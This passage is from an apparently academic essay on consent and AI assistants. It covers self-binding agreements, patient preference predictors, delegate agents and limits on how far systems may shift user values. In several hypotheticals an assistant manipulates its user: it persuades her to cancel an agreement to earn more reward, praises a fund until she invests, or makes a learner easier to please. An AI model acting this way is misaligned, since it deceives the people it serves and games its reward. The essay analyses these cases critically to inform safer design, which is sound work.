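Another objection is that consent can work against the person who gives it. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which people who agree to the use of their data help build systems that later restrict their options or shape their choices. For example, a person who shares her financial history might help train a system that later makes it harder for her to borrow. The paper also argues that people can't fully withdraw this consent, because a trained model retains the influence of their data. Removing that influence is difficult and expensive at scale.

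They are writing about personal data in AI training, but the problem would be worse for Alice. If the January judge led to lock-in, she might happily renew the agreement after five years. Her renewal would be real consent but weak evidence that the first five years had been good for her.

One reply to this objection is that every commitment restricts later choices, and people often make commitments for that reason. Nadia gives up the power to refuse treatment during an episode to keep her savings, her job and her ability to make decisions afterwards. Someone who could never bind herself would have less control over her life in that respect. This reply works when the restriction is foreseeable and temporary, but not when the effects spread beyond what the person agreed to, as when a voice actor records audiobooks and a system later uses his voice for a political endorsement.

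The developer would therefore have to keep the effects of Alice's consent separable from the rest of the product. It could save a version of the assistant from before the January judge began scoring it, and return her to that version if she left. That would not undo five years of influence on Alice herself, which is another reason for a short term.

### If she can leave whenever she likes

The remaining objection is that a directive people can revoke is pointless. If Nadia could cancel hers by shouting at a nurse, it would fail in the only situation it was for. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, therefore includes in its definition that people cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances they wrote it for. But if Alice can't revoke hers, she is in the same position as the Russian.

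Dutch law avoids the difficulty for Nadia by requiring her to repeat the signing procedure, including the assessment of her capacity, to change or withdraw her directive. She can cancel it while she is well but not by refusing treatment when she is too ill to decide. The rule works because her capacity comes and goes. Alice remains competent for all five years, so the same rule would let her cancel at any time.

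A waiting period could still give her agreement some force. Suppose she has to ask in writing to cancel, spend two weeks without the assistant and then confirm. One evening's craving would not be enough to cancel, and neither would a single conversation in which the assistant talked her into it.

The developer would also have to make sure that the assistant had nothing to gain from Alice cancelling. Suppose the January judge gives it 6 points a month, and a soothed Alice would give it 10. Under the January judge, it would earn 360 points over 60 months. If Alice cancels after a year and her current views then set the score, it would earn 12 × 6 + 48 × 10 = 552. An assistant that plans ahead would gain by persuading her to cancel. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plans as if its scoring scheme were permanent. That agent would count only the 360 points, so it would have no reason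 to persuade her.

With these changes, the agreement could hold Alice to her January views against her current wishes for two weeks, but not for five years. This wouldn't help the young Russian, who feared a lasting change of mind, but it could be enough for Alice if she is worried about weak moments and a persuasive assistant. If she still wants to leave after two weeks on her own, her having signed in January doesn't give the developer a good reason to refuse.

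## Software that predicts a patient's choice, and delegates that speak for a user

Nadia can bind her doctors because she wrote down what she wanted. Many patients who lose the capacity to decide have written nothing, or nothing that covers the treatment in question, so a relative or other surrogate decides for them. Surrogates are usually expected to follow the substituted judgment standard, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could. Some bioethicists think software could help with this. The software would model the patient, and its output would affect what happens to her, much like a substitute judge's, except that she can't contradict it.

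### Two kinds of predictor

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and record characteristics such as age and religion. The software would identify which characteristics go with which answers. Doctors could then enter an unconscious patient's characteristics and see what similar people tend to want.

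Critics thought this would fail to respect the patient, even if it was accurate, because the prediction would not draw on her own values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalised version, the P4, which they first proposed in 2024. It would be a language model further trained on material by or about one patient, such as her emails, health records and interview answers. Relatives could ask it about the exact treatment they had to decide on. They and the doctors would still make the decision, treating the output as one more piece of evidence. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version that the National University of Singapore is developing. It learns what matters to a person by taking her through structured scenarios, and it does not treat her preferences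 as fixed.

### How often the predictions are right

Relatives are not very good at predicting a patient's choice. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted the patients' answers to hypothetical questions 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

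Software has so far predicted patients' choices about as accurately as human surrogates. An early machine-learning prototype by Georg Starke and colleagues reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%. Earp and colleagues cite this as a promising result and note the irony that Starke had criticized the personalized patient preference predictor (P4). They also cite evidence that even the population version, which uses only basic demographic data, could be as accurate as surrogates.

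Any such figure is less impressive when the patients' answers varied little. If 70% of people would make the same choice, a program that always predicted that choice would be right 70% of the time without using any information about individual patients.

Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people and had a language model imitate each of them. On a general social survey, the imitations matched people's answers about 85% as often as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say a similar score on treatment choices would be much better than most surrogates manage. But if people repeated 80% of their answers, the imitations matched only 68%, the same as the surrogates.

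A language model can also fail to use information it is given. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving language models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time in one version of the task and 76% of the time in a version that allowed for indecision.

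All these tests compare predictions with what people say they would choose, but Earp and colleagues want the P4 to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would not have chosen it. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles kept her from agreeing to a drip while she was competent. They would still want her to have the medicine. This makes the P4 partly an idealised judge, and a test against stated choices would mark it wrong for doing what they intend. It also gives the patient less say than she had while competent, when doctors would normally have had to accept her refusal, whatever the reason for it.

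### The right answer for the wrong reasons

Suppose Ruth is unconscious, and the population version predicts that she would refuse a ventilator. The prediction is based mainly on her being 81, widowed and living in the north. If she could speak, she might give other reasons for her choice, such as her faith or her grandchildren. She might also be offended that anyone considered her postcode relevant to whether she is kept alive.

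Defenders reply that the software uses Ruth's postcode as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for wanting it. A nurse can likewise tell from a patient's wince that he is in pain, even though the wince doesn't cause the pain. Earp and colleagues add that it helps to know whether a grandfather wants treatment even if nobody knows why. This seems right as long as Ruth cannot speak, since she presumably cares more about getting the treatment she wants than about how her daughter worked out what it was.

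The personalised version could also point to the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues imagine it citing an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live without being able to communicate. His family could look up the email and decide how much weight to give it. However, Marchegiani (2026) points out in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that nobody can currently trace such a model's output to particular messages in its training data. Even if the email is real and relevant, it may not have affected the prediction.

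The bioethicist Marco Annoni makes a different objection, which would apply even to a predictor that was always right and used only the patient's own reasons. As Marchegiani summarises it, autonomy includes taking part in a decision as well as getting the right result. Earp and colleagues answered that the P4 is connected to the patient's values because it draws on what she said and did. Annoni was not persuaded, because he thinks respect for autonomy requires preferences that the patient expressed "through some specific act of self-determination", such as signing a directive. A remark in an email shows an attitude, but she may never have meant it to decide anything.

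Annoni is right that a prediction isn't a decision, and Dworkin similarly denied that a predicted choice counts as an exercise of precedent autonomy. But this isn't a strong reason to avoid using the software for Ruth. She can't take part in the decision, and she still won't have made it if her daughter guesses what she would want. The objection is a reason not to treat the prediction as Ruth's own instruction, which her daughter would then have no right to question.

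Even if no one intends it, a distressed family may find it hard to disagree with a definite answer from a machine, especially one that imitates the patient's way of writing. Sim and Choo (2026) raise a related concern in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* about AI agents that represent a patient's values in care planning. An agent that seems to reinterpret those values may displace the surrogate's judgment and make it unclear who is responsible for the decision.

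### Showing the family what the patient said

Marchegiani thinks the P4 is the wrong tool altogether. If a patient's messages contain clear evidence of what she wants, the family can read them, so the prediction is unnecessary. If they don't, the model relies on patterns from its general training, so its prediction is no more personal than one based on age and religion, and is more misleading because it looks personal.

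Marchegiani's most useful example is a woman who would be completely paralysed if she survived a car crash. For most of her life she belonged to a church that regarded withdrawing life support from paralysed people as a sin, and she often said she agreed. More recently, she told a close friend that she was having doubts, but kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani expects a P4 to predict that she would want life support, because the old view appears far more often in her messages. If so, she would be held to her old values because of how the P4 was trained, though nobody had chosen that. Giving recent messages more weight would not solve the problem, because she was still telling her family the old view when she confided in her friend.

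Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's records and show the family, word for word, what she wrote on both sides of the question. Each passage would come with its date, its context and a link to the original. The family would see one recent conversation with a friend beside years of messages to relatives, and could consider why they differed.

This is a good way to deal with conflicting evidence, but it reduces privacy. The daughter might learn about her mother's doubts, or an affair, from a conversation her mother never meant her to see. Marchegiani accepts that her system would expose more than a P4 would, and suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could check the results first.

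Her dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is indirect. The small neural network in the kidney study used people's earlier choices to predict how they would choose between patients they had not yet compared, so the earlier choices were informative without containing the answer. A person's remarks about risk, pain and dependence over twenty years may be informative in the same way. A retrieval system could find 200 of these remarks for the family, but combining them is difficult, and software might do it better than a tired relative. A hospital could use both retrieval and prediction, and show the prediction only after the family had read the remarks.

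### Signing the predictor beforehand

The patient could also approve the predictor while she is still competent. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, in *Beyond presumed autonomy*, accept Annoni's criticism of the current design and propose a "P4-assisted living will". The patient would formally consent to using the P4 and then check that the resulting living will matches her values. Earp and colleagues welcome a similar suggestion, in which the software drafts a directive for her to edit or approve.

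If Ruth reads forty predicted answers, changes six and signs the result, she has made the kind of decision Annoni asks for. The software has only helped her write an advance directive. But when she becomes ill, she may need a decision that those answers don't cover. Letting the software make it is more like appointing a proxy. This is not strange in principle, since people already appoint a sister or a friend without approving each decision in advance. But unlike a sister or a friend, the software can't explain itself or take responsibility. Consent to such an appointment should meet much the same conditions as Nadia's directive, including a clear trigger and a way to revoke it.

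People may also sign whatever the software has filled in. A clinic could guard against this by asking Ruth several of the questions before showing her any predictions. She would have to think about those questions herself, and comparing her answers with the predictions would show how well the software predicts her own choices, which matters more to her than its average accuracy.

### A patient who disagrees with his model

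An institution may consult a model of a person even when that person is competent to answer for themselves. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) imagine Diego, a patient receiving care for depression and anxiety. His clinic builds a model of him from therapy transcripts, sleep data and other records, and uses it to test possible treatments before trying them on him. Diego says that involving his family would be harmful, but the model predicts that it would help. They ask whether Diego's account or the model's prediction should guide his care.

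Part of what Diego says is a forecast, and he could be wrong. The model might correctly predict that he would take his medication more reliably if his mother knew about it, and his therapist could reasonably tell him so. But he is also deciding who gets to know about his illness. The model's prediction may give him a reason to reconsider, but it doesn't give the clinic permission to phone his mother.

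Bonagiri and colleagues recommend treating a model's authority as delegated for a particular purpose, and letting the person it models inspect and revoke that delegation. The person should also be able to correct the model and retire it once it is out of date. In their example, Diego never interacts with the system himself. These protections suit him better than a more accurate model would, because that model could still be used without his knowledge.

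### A delegate its owner can correct

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public website they built that offers some of these protections. On Habermolt, AI agents take part in group discussions on behalf of absent users. An agent first interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text document called its memory. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where its memory seems to contain enough to represent her. It writes a short opinion in her name, ranks the statements other agents have proposed as a group position, and may add one of its own.

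The site picks the winning statement with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements two at a time using everyone's rankings. If an agent adds a statement later, the site places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the other agents update theirs. The user can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking or her agent's proposed statement at any time, and the site then recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows her something her agent did that may have misrepresented her. Another language model chooses what to show by comparing the agent's actions with its memory, so it can easily miss an error in the memory.

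At the time of the study, the site had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic, with average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649 on a scale where identical texts score 1. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own tendencies were replacing information about the user. That is plausible, but only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may already have more unusual views.

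Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. Language models judged the site's method the most representative, based on the agents' profiles and opinions, but the users themselves might have disagreed.

Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, busy, or unaware of what their agents had written, since the design doesn't require users to know about most of the discussions their agents join. Counting their silence as approval would make the agents appear to represent people extremely well. The same problem could affect Ruth's living will if she signs it without reading it.

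When a user revises an opinion her agent wrote, the site can't tell whether the agent misrepresented her or she has changed her mind. Similar opinions it wrote earlier are probably wrong too if it misrepresented her, but they may have been accurate at the time if she has changed her mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking her which it is when she makes the revision. At present, the correction is added to the agent's memory and affects what it writes in future, but she would have to find and fix the old opinions herself, which takes longer the more the agent has done for her.

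### Filling a silence and outvoting an answer

Even if Ruth's predictor and Diego's model were equally accurate, it would be reasonable to rely on the first and wrong to follow the second. Ruth has given no answer, so the only alternative to her predictor is other people's guesses, and being more accurate than they are is a good reason to use it. Diego has given an answer, and following his model instead would mean overruling him.

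If a model's prediction differs from what Diego now thinks, either the prediction is wrong or it describes a different view, such as the one he held when he started treatment or the one he would hold after more time to reflect. In the second case, the clinic needs a reason to prefer that view to his current one, and the model's accuracy is not such a reason. Nadia's doctors have a reason because she gave them authority in advance and has since lost the capacity to decide, whereas Diego has given no such authority and can still decide for himself.

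The same distinction applies to training. Suppose Alice rates 30 of the 1,000 things her assistant does in a year. A developer who uses a model of her present views to estimate the other 970 ratings is filling in where she gave no opinion. If the developer also replaces her 30 ratings with predictions of what she would have said in January, those predictions override her own judgments.

Alice's silence is a weaker reason to rely on a model than Ruth's, though, because the developer could ask Alice. How far a model may go without asking should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily she could undo it. A delegate that ranks statements in an online discussion can reasonably act first and let her correct it later, provided she finds out what it did, but one that can sign a contract for her should ask first.

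We have assumed so far that the model is accurate, but actual models of people fall well short of this. Their errors matter more when a prediction overrides what a person says than when the person has said nothing. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins, which are language models given detailed information about a real person, in this case the person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then answered new questions in 19 studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. The table compares the full twins with simpler alternatives. Accuracy measures how close the predicted answers were to the real ones, and correlation measures how well the predictions captured differences between people.

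| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it answered at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing, but a language model answered | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Within the study's margin of error, the twins were no more accurate with the extra answers than with demographic facts alone, though the correlation improved. A twin this weak could still be useful if Ruth had no relatives and nobody knew anything about her wishes. But if its prediction differed from the answer of a person who was there to ask, the twin would most likely be wrong.

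A digital twin with the power to overrule people would make more mistakes about some of them than others. Peng and colleagues found that twins stereotyped people and were too rational, so such a twin would tend to overrule people who were unlike others of their age or politics, and people whose choices didn't look sensible on paper. They are the people who most need protection from someone else's idea of what they really want. The twins dated from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes, but that wouldn't give a twin the authority to overrule anyone.

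### If the answer was manipulated

The distinction between supplying a missing answer and overriding a given one is hardest to defend when the person's answer may not be her own. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to move her savings into a fund that the assistant has been praising for weeks. A perfect model of Alice as she was before the praise started predicts that she would refuse. Someone might argue that a manipulated answer doesn't count as an answer, so the model is only supplying a missing one.

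The argument is half right. Deception can deprive a decision of its authority, just as fraud can undo a contract. But when a court sets aside a contract because one side lied, it usually releases the victim to decide what to do next, rather than writing the contract she would otherwise have signed. If the assistant lied to Alice about the fund, her instruction shouldn't count, but someone can tell her about the lie and ask her again.

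When Alice's decision differs from what a model of her preferences predicts, that doesn't show that anyone manipulated her. Suppose she makes 1,000 decisions in a year. In 10 of them she decides differently because the assistant manipulated her, and in 50 because she changed her mind without being manipulated. A perfect model of her preferences in January would predict a different choice in all 60. If the developer let the model's predictions overrule her each time, this would override 50 legitimate decisions to stop 10 manipulated ones. To tell them apart, somebody has to look at how she reached each decision. A reviewer can do that using the record of her conversations with the assistant, without a model of her preferences.

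The model can still help the reviewer decide where to look, since checking 60 decisions is much less work than checking 1,000. It can also justify a short delay when a mistake would be hard to undo. If Alice really wants the fund, holding the transfer until the next morning while an independent adviser explains what the assistant did does her very little harm, whereas the same delay to her burger order would leave her without dinner.

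Alice may still want to invest after hearing the whole story, including the assistant's weeks of sales talk. If she understands it and can weigh it, the transfer should go ahead, even though the model still predicts that she would have refused in January. But the developer can decline to reward the assistant for the transfer, since a reward would reinforce the sales talk just because Alice didn't mind it once she knew.

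## Learning to love jazz: influence invited and influence imposed

Alice's assistant praised the fund for weeks without her asking. If she had asked it to teach her about investing and had come to like the fund that way, most people would worry much less, even if her savings ended up in the same place. A defender of substitute judges can therefore propose that the judge accept changes a person asked for and disregard those an agent imposed on her. This would let legitimate changes count without rewarding manipulation.

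The researcher Nora Ammann has studied what separates the two kinds of change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, argues that people's values can change, that some of those changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect people's values. A designer can therefore fail by building a system that causes illegitimate changes or one that prevents legitimate ones.

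### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann compares three people. Daniel fell asleep when a jazz-loving friend took him to a concert, but he suspects he is missing something valuable. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. He struggles to concentrate at first but eventually loves jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no view of jazz until a recommender system starts showing Finley videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz, goes to concerts and reads books about it.

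Loving jazz is harmless, and all three end up loving it, so anything wrong with Elsa's change must lie in how it happened. Ammann judges such changes by how far the person determined the process and whether they could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings freely, but the cult then undermined her ability to choose. The company's commercial interests influenced what Finley saw, and such systems can encourage compulsive watching, but nobody drugged Finley. Ammann thinks Finley's case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

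She doesn't claim the test is complete, and wants to try it on parenting and education. These cases will be difficult, because a four-year-old can't direct her own upbringing, yet hardly anyone thinks her parents wrong her by teaching her to share. Being able to stop can't be strictly necessary for adults either, since someone who carefully decides to have a child still can't halt the resulting change halfway.

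The test also rules out some changes with good results. Ammann accepts that it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. She thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes. That seems right, since anyone with the power to make everyone peaceful could probably make them obedient too.

Preventing legitimate change is harder to notice. Ammann imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If it optimises for the values he already has, it will never suggest anything he would have to learn to like. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which people express a value as a simple measure and then stop noticing whatever the measure leaves out, as when students who concentrate on grades lose their curiosity. The assistant hasn't forbidden George anything, so he has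 nothing to complain about and may never find out what he missed. Ammann still counts this as a harm. One of her reasons, which comes from John Stuart Mill, is that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they need room to change their minds.

### What the scores leave out

Suppose an AI music teacher helps Daniel, the cult uses an AI recruiter on Elsa, and each of the three has one free evening a week for 50 weeks. In this invented example, each would score an evening of jazz at −2 and an evening at home with a film at +3 before the change. Afterwards, each scores an evening of jazz at +8.

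| What happens | Score from the person untouched by the system | Score from the actual later person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes them, and they watch films | 150 | 150 |
| The teacher succeeds, and Daniel goes to hear jazz | −100 | 400 |
| The recruiter succeeds, and Elsa goes to hear jazz | −100 | 400 |
| The recommender succeeds, and Finley goes to hear jazz | −100 | 400 |

A judge that the system hasn't influenced deducts 250 points from both the teacher and the cult, and the actual later person rewards both equally. Daniel and Elsa differ in their histories, which the scores don't reflect, just as the same set of numbers fitted both Bob and Diana.

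This criticism of the untouched judge is a little unfair. The early Daniel finds jazz dull, but he also wants to learn to love it, and a fuller model of him would include that wish. He might give the lessons 300 points, while the early Elsa would give her conditioning none. Whether this answers the criticism depends on how well people can value something they don't yet understand.

### Wanting something before you understand it

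The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem prominent in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, an experience transforms people epistemically if it teaches them what something is like and they could not have learned this otherwise, and personally if it changes such things as their core preferences and goals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives her example of durian, a strong-smelling fruit. Hearing that it smells like dead rats doesn't tell you what tasting it is like or how much you will value the taste, so you learn something new when you taste it. Falling in love can transform you personally as well, by changing what you care about.

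Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, discuss whether someone who foresees such a change should decide only by the preferences she has beforehand. She faces the same choice between judges, but about her own life. Daniel can agree to the lessons, but he can't yet give informed approval to the person they will make him. His invitation therefore authorises the process more than the result, so it is important that he can stop.

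In practice he has many chances to stop. Thomason's *Aspiration*, a review of the philosopher Agnes Callard's book of the same name, explains why Callard doesn't think people become parents in a single leap into the unknown. They imagine parenthood, read about it and watch other people's children, and the decision is one moment in a long process.

Callard uses the term "aspiration" for working to acquire a new value. She holds that aspirants act on proleptic reasons, which she introduced in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016). These reasons appeal partly to the person as she is now and partly to a value that only the person she is trying to become will fully see. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) retells her example of two students in a music class. One wants a good grade and wouldn't mind getting it without understanding music. The other also wants the grade, and may have to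 promise herself chocolate to sit through a symphony, but she would refuse any shortcut that didn't help her appreciate music.

Callard (2018) adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson in the chapter *The Problem of Self-Creation*. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, its arrival seems not to be her own doing. Callard thinks the dilemma can't be solved while the earlier self sets the standard. She therefore gives authority to the later self, which matters for the choice of judge because the later self's values determine whether the earlier efforts succeeded or failed.

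If she is right, an earlier-self judge is the wrong judge for anyone who aspires to something. An idealised judge has a similar problem if it only works out the implications of values the person already has. But Callard's argument doesn't give Elsa's later self the same authority, because Elsa was not working towards becoming that person. The cult did the work in her place, whereas Callard says that parents, teachers and lovers typically transform people only by helping with work those people do themselves.

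Katsafanas doubts that aspiration needs a special kind of reason. He once hated running but wanted to enjoy it, because it took him outdoors and cleared his mind. As he kept at it, running became easier, and he discovered new pleasures, such as control over his fatigue. He gained more reasons to run, and each was an ordinary one. A music student can likewise give an ordinary reason, such as that people she respects love music.

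This account is simpler than Callard's, and it means that a judge based on the early Daniel could recognise some of his reasons for taking lessons. But an earlier self is still an inadequate judge. The pleasures Katsafanas discovered by running were not among his reasons for starting, so a judge based on him as he was on his first day would leave them out.

### Letting only invited changes count

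The reply based on this asymmetry is that a judge should start from the person's earlier preferences and update them when she changes in a way she invited. We can write this as

θᴶₜ = θ₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₜcₜ.

Here θᴶₜ is the preferences the judge uses at time t, θ₀ is the person's starting preferences, and each c is a later change in them. The weight w is 1 if the person invited the change or the agent had no part in it, and 0 if the agent imposed it. Daniel's judge gains a love of jazz, so the score for his 50 evenings rises from −100 to 400. Elsa's judge does not, so her recruiter's score stays at −100.

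This answers the freezing objection in Daniel's case, and the recruiter still gains nothing. But the override objection remains for Elsa, who now loves jazz and may still love it long after she leaves the cult.

It also brings back an incentive that the substitute judges were meant to remove. Suppose Daniel's teacher could make him a discerning listener, who would give an average evening 4 points, or an undiscriminating one, who would give it 10. He invited the lessons, so either change updates the judge, and a teacher that plans ahead will score higher by making him easy to please. The designer could prevent this with a path-specific objective, or with an agent that plans as if its present judge were permanent, like the simpler agent Everitt and colleagues describe. The lessons would then score points only by satisfying Daniel's present wish to learn, and the judge would update afterwards.

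### When an invitation is not enough

The formula assumes that someone can separate a person's changes and label each one. Suppose a man asks a therapy chatbot to cure his fear of flying. It turns out that he mostly dreads his work trips, and after three months he has lost both his fear and his ambition. He asked for help with the fear, so that change counts, but he didn't ask to lose his ambition. However, he may be calm about flying partly because he no longer cares about the promotion that required it. A judge that accepts only the first change represents a man who never existed, one who is unafraid of flying but still desperate for promotion.

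A good therapist often has to go beyond the original request, so forbidding this would make therapy worse. The chatbot could instead say that his trouble seems to be about his job and ask whether he wants to discuss it. If he agrees, he has broadened his invitation to include that topic. He will already have had some therapy by then, but he can still refuse, and he knows what he is agreeing to.

An agent can also cause someone to invite its influence. Suppose an assistant mentions meditation retreats every day for a month, until Alice asks it to teach her to meditate. Requiring that no earlier influence caused the invitation would exclude Daniel's case too, because he became curious about jazz after his friend took him to a concert. Callard discusses Jean Hampton's view that people author themselves when they develop traits they want, and not "ones that others prefer that you want". But a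 trait can be both, since Daniel's friend presumably wanted him to like jazz and Daniel came to want that too.

The way the friend influenced him matters most. She took him to one concert openly, and he could have declined the next. The assistant's daily remarks are more troubling if training rewarded it for getting Alice to ask, particularly if she didn't know that. A designer therefore needs some account of legitimate influence before they can tell a good invitation from a bad one. The distinction between invited and imposed influence depends on that account, so it can't supply all of it.

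A person may also invite many small changes that add up to one she would not have invited all at once. Suppose that 300 times in a year, Alice asks her assistant to go a little easier on her diet, and each time her own standard relaxes by 1%. If her standard began at 100, it ends at about 5. She invited every step, but she might have been horrified by a proposal to go straight to 5. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformative experiences arise gradually and cumulatively, so this is not peculiar to software.

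Daniel's love of jazz also grew in small steps, but he knew what change he was aiming for, whereas Alice might never notice how much she has changed. From time to time, the assistant could show her what she wanted at the start and how much that has changed since, and offer to go back. If she sees the whole change and keeps it, the fact that it happened in small steps is no longer a good reason to discount it.

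Some legitimate influence is uninvited. If the assistant warns Alice that grapefruit interacts with her medicine, she may stop ordering it although she never asked for advice. This case is easy because the warning changed only her beliefs, and the developer can give the judge the same fact. But suppose she orders bacon and the assistant truthfully mentions how the farm treats its pigs. She is appalled and becomes a vegetarian. The formula would give this influence no weight because she didn't invite it, even though learning an unwelcome truth is one of the best reasons anyone has for changing their values. The judge would therefore go on rewarding the assistant for getting her bacon.

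Influencing Alice with true statements isn't always acceptable. An assistant that knows 1,000 true things about food could mention only the 20 that make her easier to please. A single relevant warning that she is free to ignore seems acceptable, but a year of carefully chosen facts may amount to manipulation, even if she could verify every one.

### Limiting how far a system may move someone

One way to avoid classifying each influence is to limit the total. Kanwal and Tran propose this under the name bounded influence. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

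Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

E stands for the expected value and d for a measure of distance, so Δ(t) is the gap at time t between the person the system is expected to produce and the one the baseline would produce. A policy is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step.

B is a budget for the whole period, and Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as the largest shift permitted in a single step. Neither formula includes a term for whether the person asked for the change.

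The budget would catch Alice's 300 small steps if their total exceeded it, but its effect on Daniel is less welcome. The figures in the next table, also invented, rate each person's liking for jazz from 0 to 10. Everyone in the table would have stayed at 0 under the baseline.

| What happens over ten weeks | Weekly gap | Total | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons raise Daniel's liking by 1 a week for five weeks, and it stays there | 1, 2, 3, 4, then 5 for six weeks | 40 | 5 |
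| A recruiter raises Elsa's liking to 5 in the first week, and it stays there | 5 for ten weeks | 50 | 5 |
| An advertiser raises somebody's liking to 5 for one week, sells them a costly set of records, and the liking fades | 5, then 0 for nine weeks | 5 | 5 |

A budget of 45 would allow Daniel's lessons and forbid Elsa's conditioning, but the recruiter could stay within the budget by working as slowly as the teacher. The advertiser uses the least budget, although its victim may have the most to regret. Because the formula adds up the gap every week, a lasting change uses more of the budget than a passing one. Daniel therefore continues to use the budget after his lessons end, and his total over a full year would be 250.

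The limit on each step doesn't separate these cases either. Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures how far the person is from the baseline, not how far she has moved since the week before. A limit on the weekly increase in the gap would distinguish Daniel's 1 from Elsa's 5. Using expected values leaves another loophole. If a system were equally likely to raise someone's liking by 5 or lower it by 5, the average would match the baseline and the gap would be zero, though the system would certainly have changed them.

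Kanwal and Tran think the baseline should depend on the setting. Doing very little may be appropriate in some settings, but in education they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. If Daniel's AI teacher changed him exactly as much as a human teacher would have, it would use none of its budget. This is a sensible way to allow for teaching, but an AI recruiter for a cult would also use none if the designer compared it with a human recruiter. Choosing a baseline therefore requires judging that teaching is acceptable and recruitment isn't. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the tolerances open, and describe such choices as partly normative.

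Another of their constraints is closer to the second half of Ammann's test. It says that a system uncertain about a person's preferences should favour actions that preserve her ability to shape her own future, including her ability to develop different preferences. A designer can check part of this without knowing what anyone is thinking. Finley's recommender could have a control that stops jazz videos for a month, and the designer could test whether it works, whether people can find it, and whether the system then pushes them back towards jazz. If the control didn't work, that would be good evidence against the legitimacy of Finley's change, though a working control wouldn't prove the change was legitimate.

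### Preferences about how one's preferences may change

A user could also set the limits herself. Kanwal and Tran use constraints called meta-preferences, a term they take from Franklin and colleagues, to restrict how a system may change a person over time. In their formal sketch the constraints come from the framework, but a developer could ask each user for her own. Alice might write that the assistant may introduce her to new food, should always tell her about health risks, and must never frighten her or try to change how she votes.

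These instructions would settle several of the difficult cases. The request for health warnings is a standing invitation, so the assistant wouldn't need a new one each time. The man with the fear of flying could say whether he wanted the chatbot to discuss the rest of his life. Alice could ask for a summary every three months of how her requests had changed. Such rules would have more authority than a limit the developer chose for her, because she would have chosen them herself.

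But preferences about change can also change. After her conditioning, Elsa may want the cult to influence her as much as it likes. Holding her to her original rules would protect her from the cult, but the same policy would bind someone who grew up believing that she should never question her religion and now wants to hear the arguments against it. If the developer fixes people's preferences about change, they can't revise those preferences, but if the agent can alter those preferences freely, it can manipulate them too.

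A reasonable compromise is to delay some changes briefly. Alice could change her ordinary requests at once, but a change to her rules about influence might take effect only after two weeks, and she would receive a summary of what the assistant had said to her about those rules. The delay resembles the waiting period for leaving a self-binding agreement.

Most users will never write such rules, so a developer also needs a default. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) provides some evidence of what people would want. It reanalyses answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, whom an earlier survey had asked to imagine instructing an AI language model how to behave. They were asked to describe, in two to five sentences, the characteristics it should consistently show, and could add "what behaviours or content you don't want to see".

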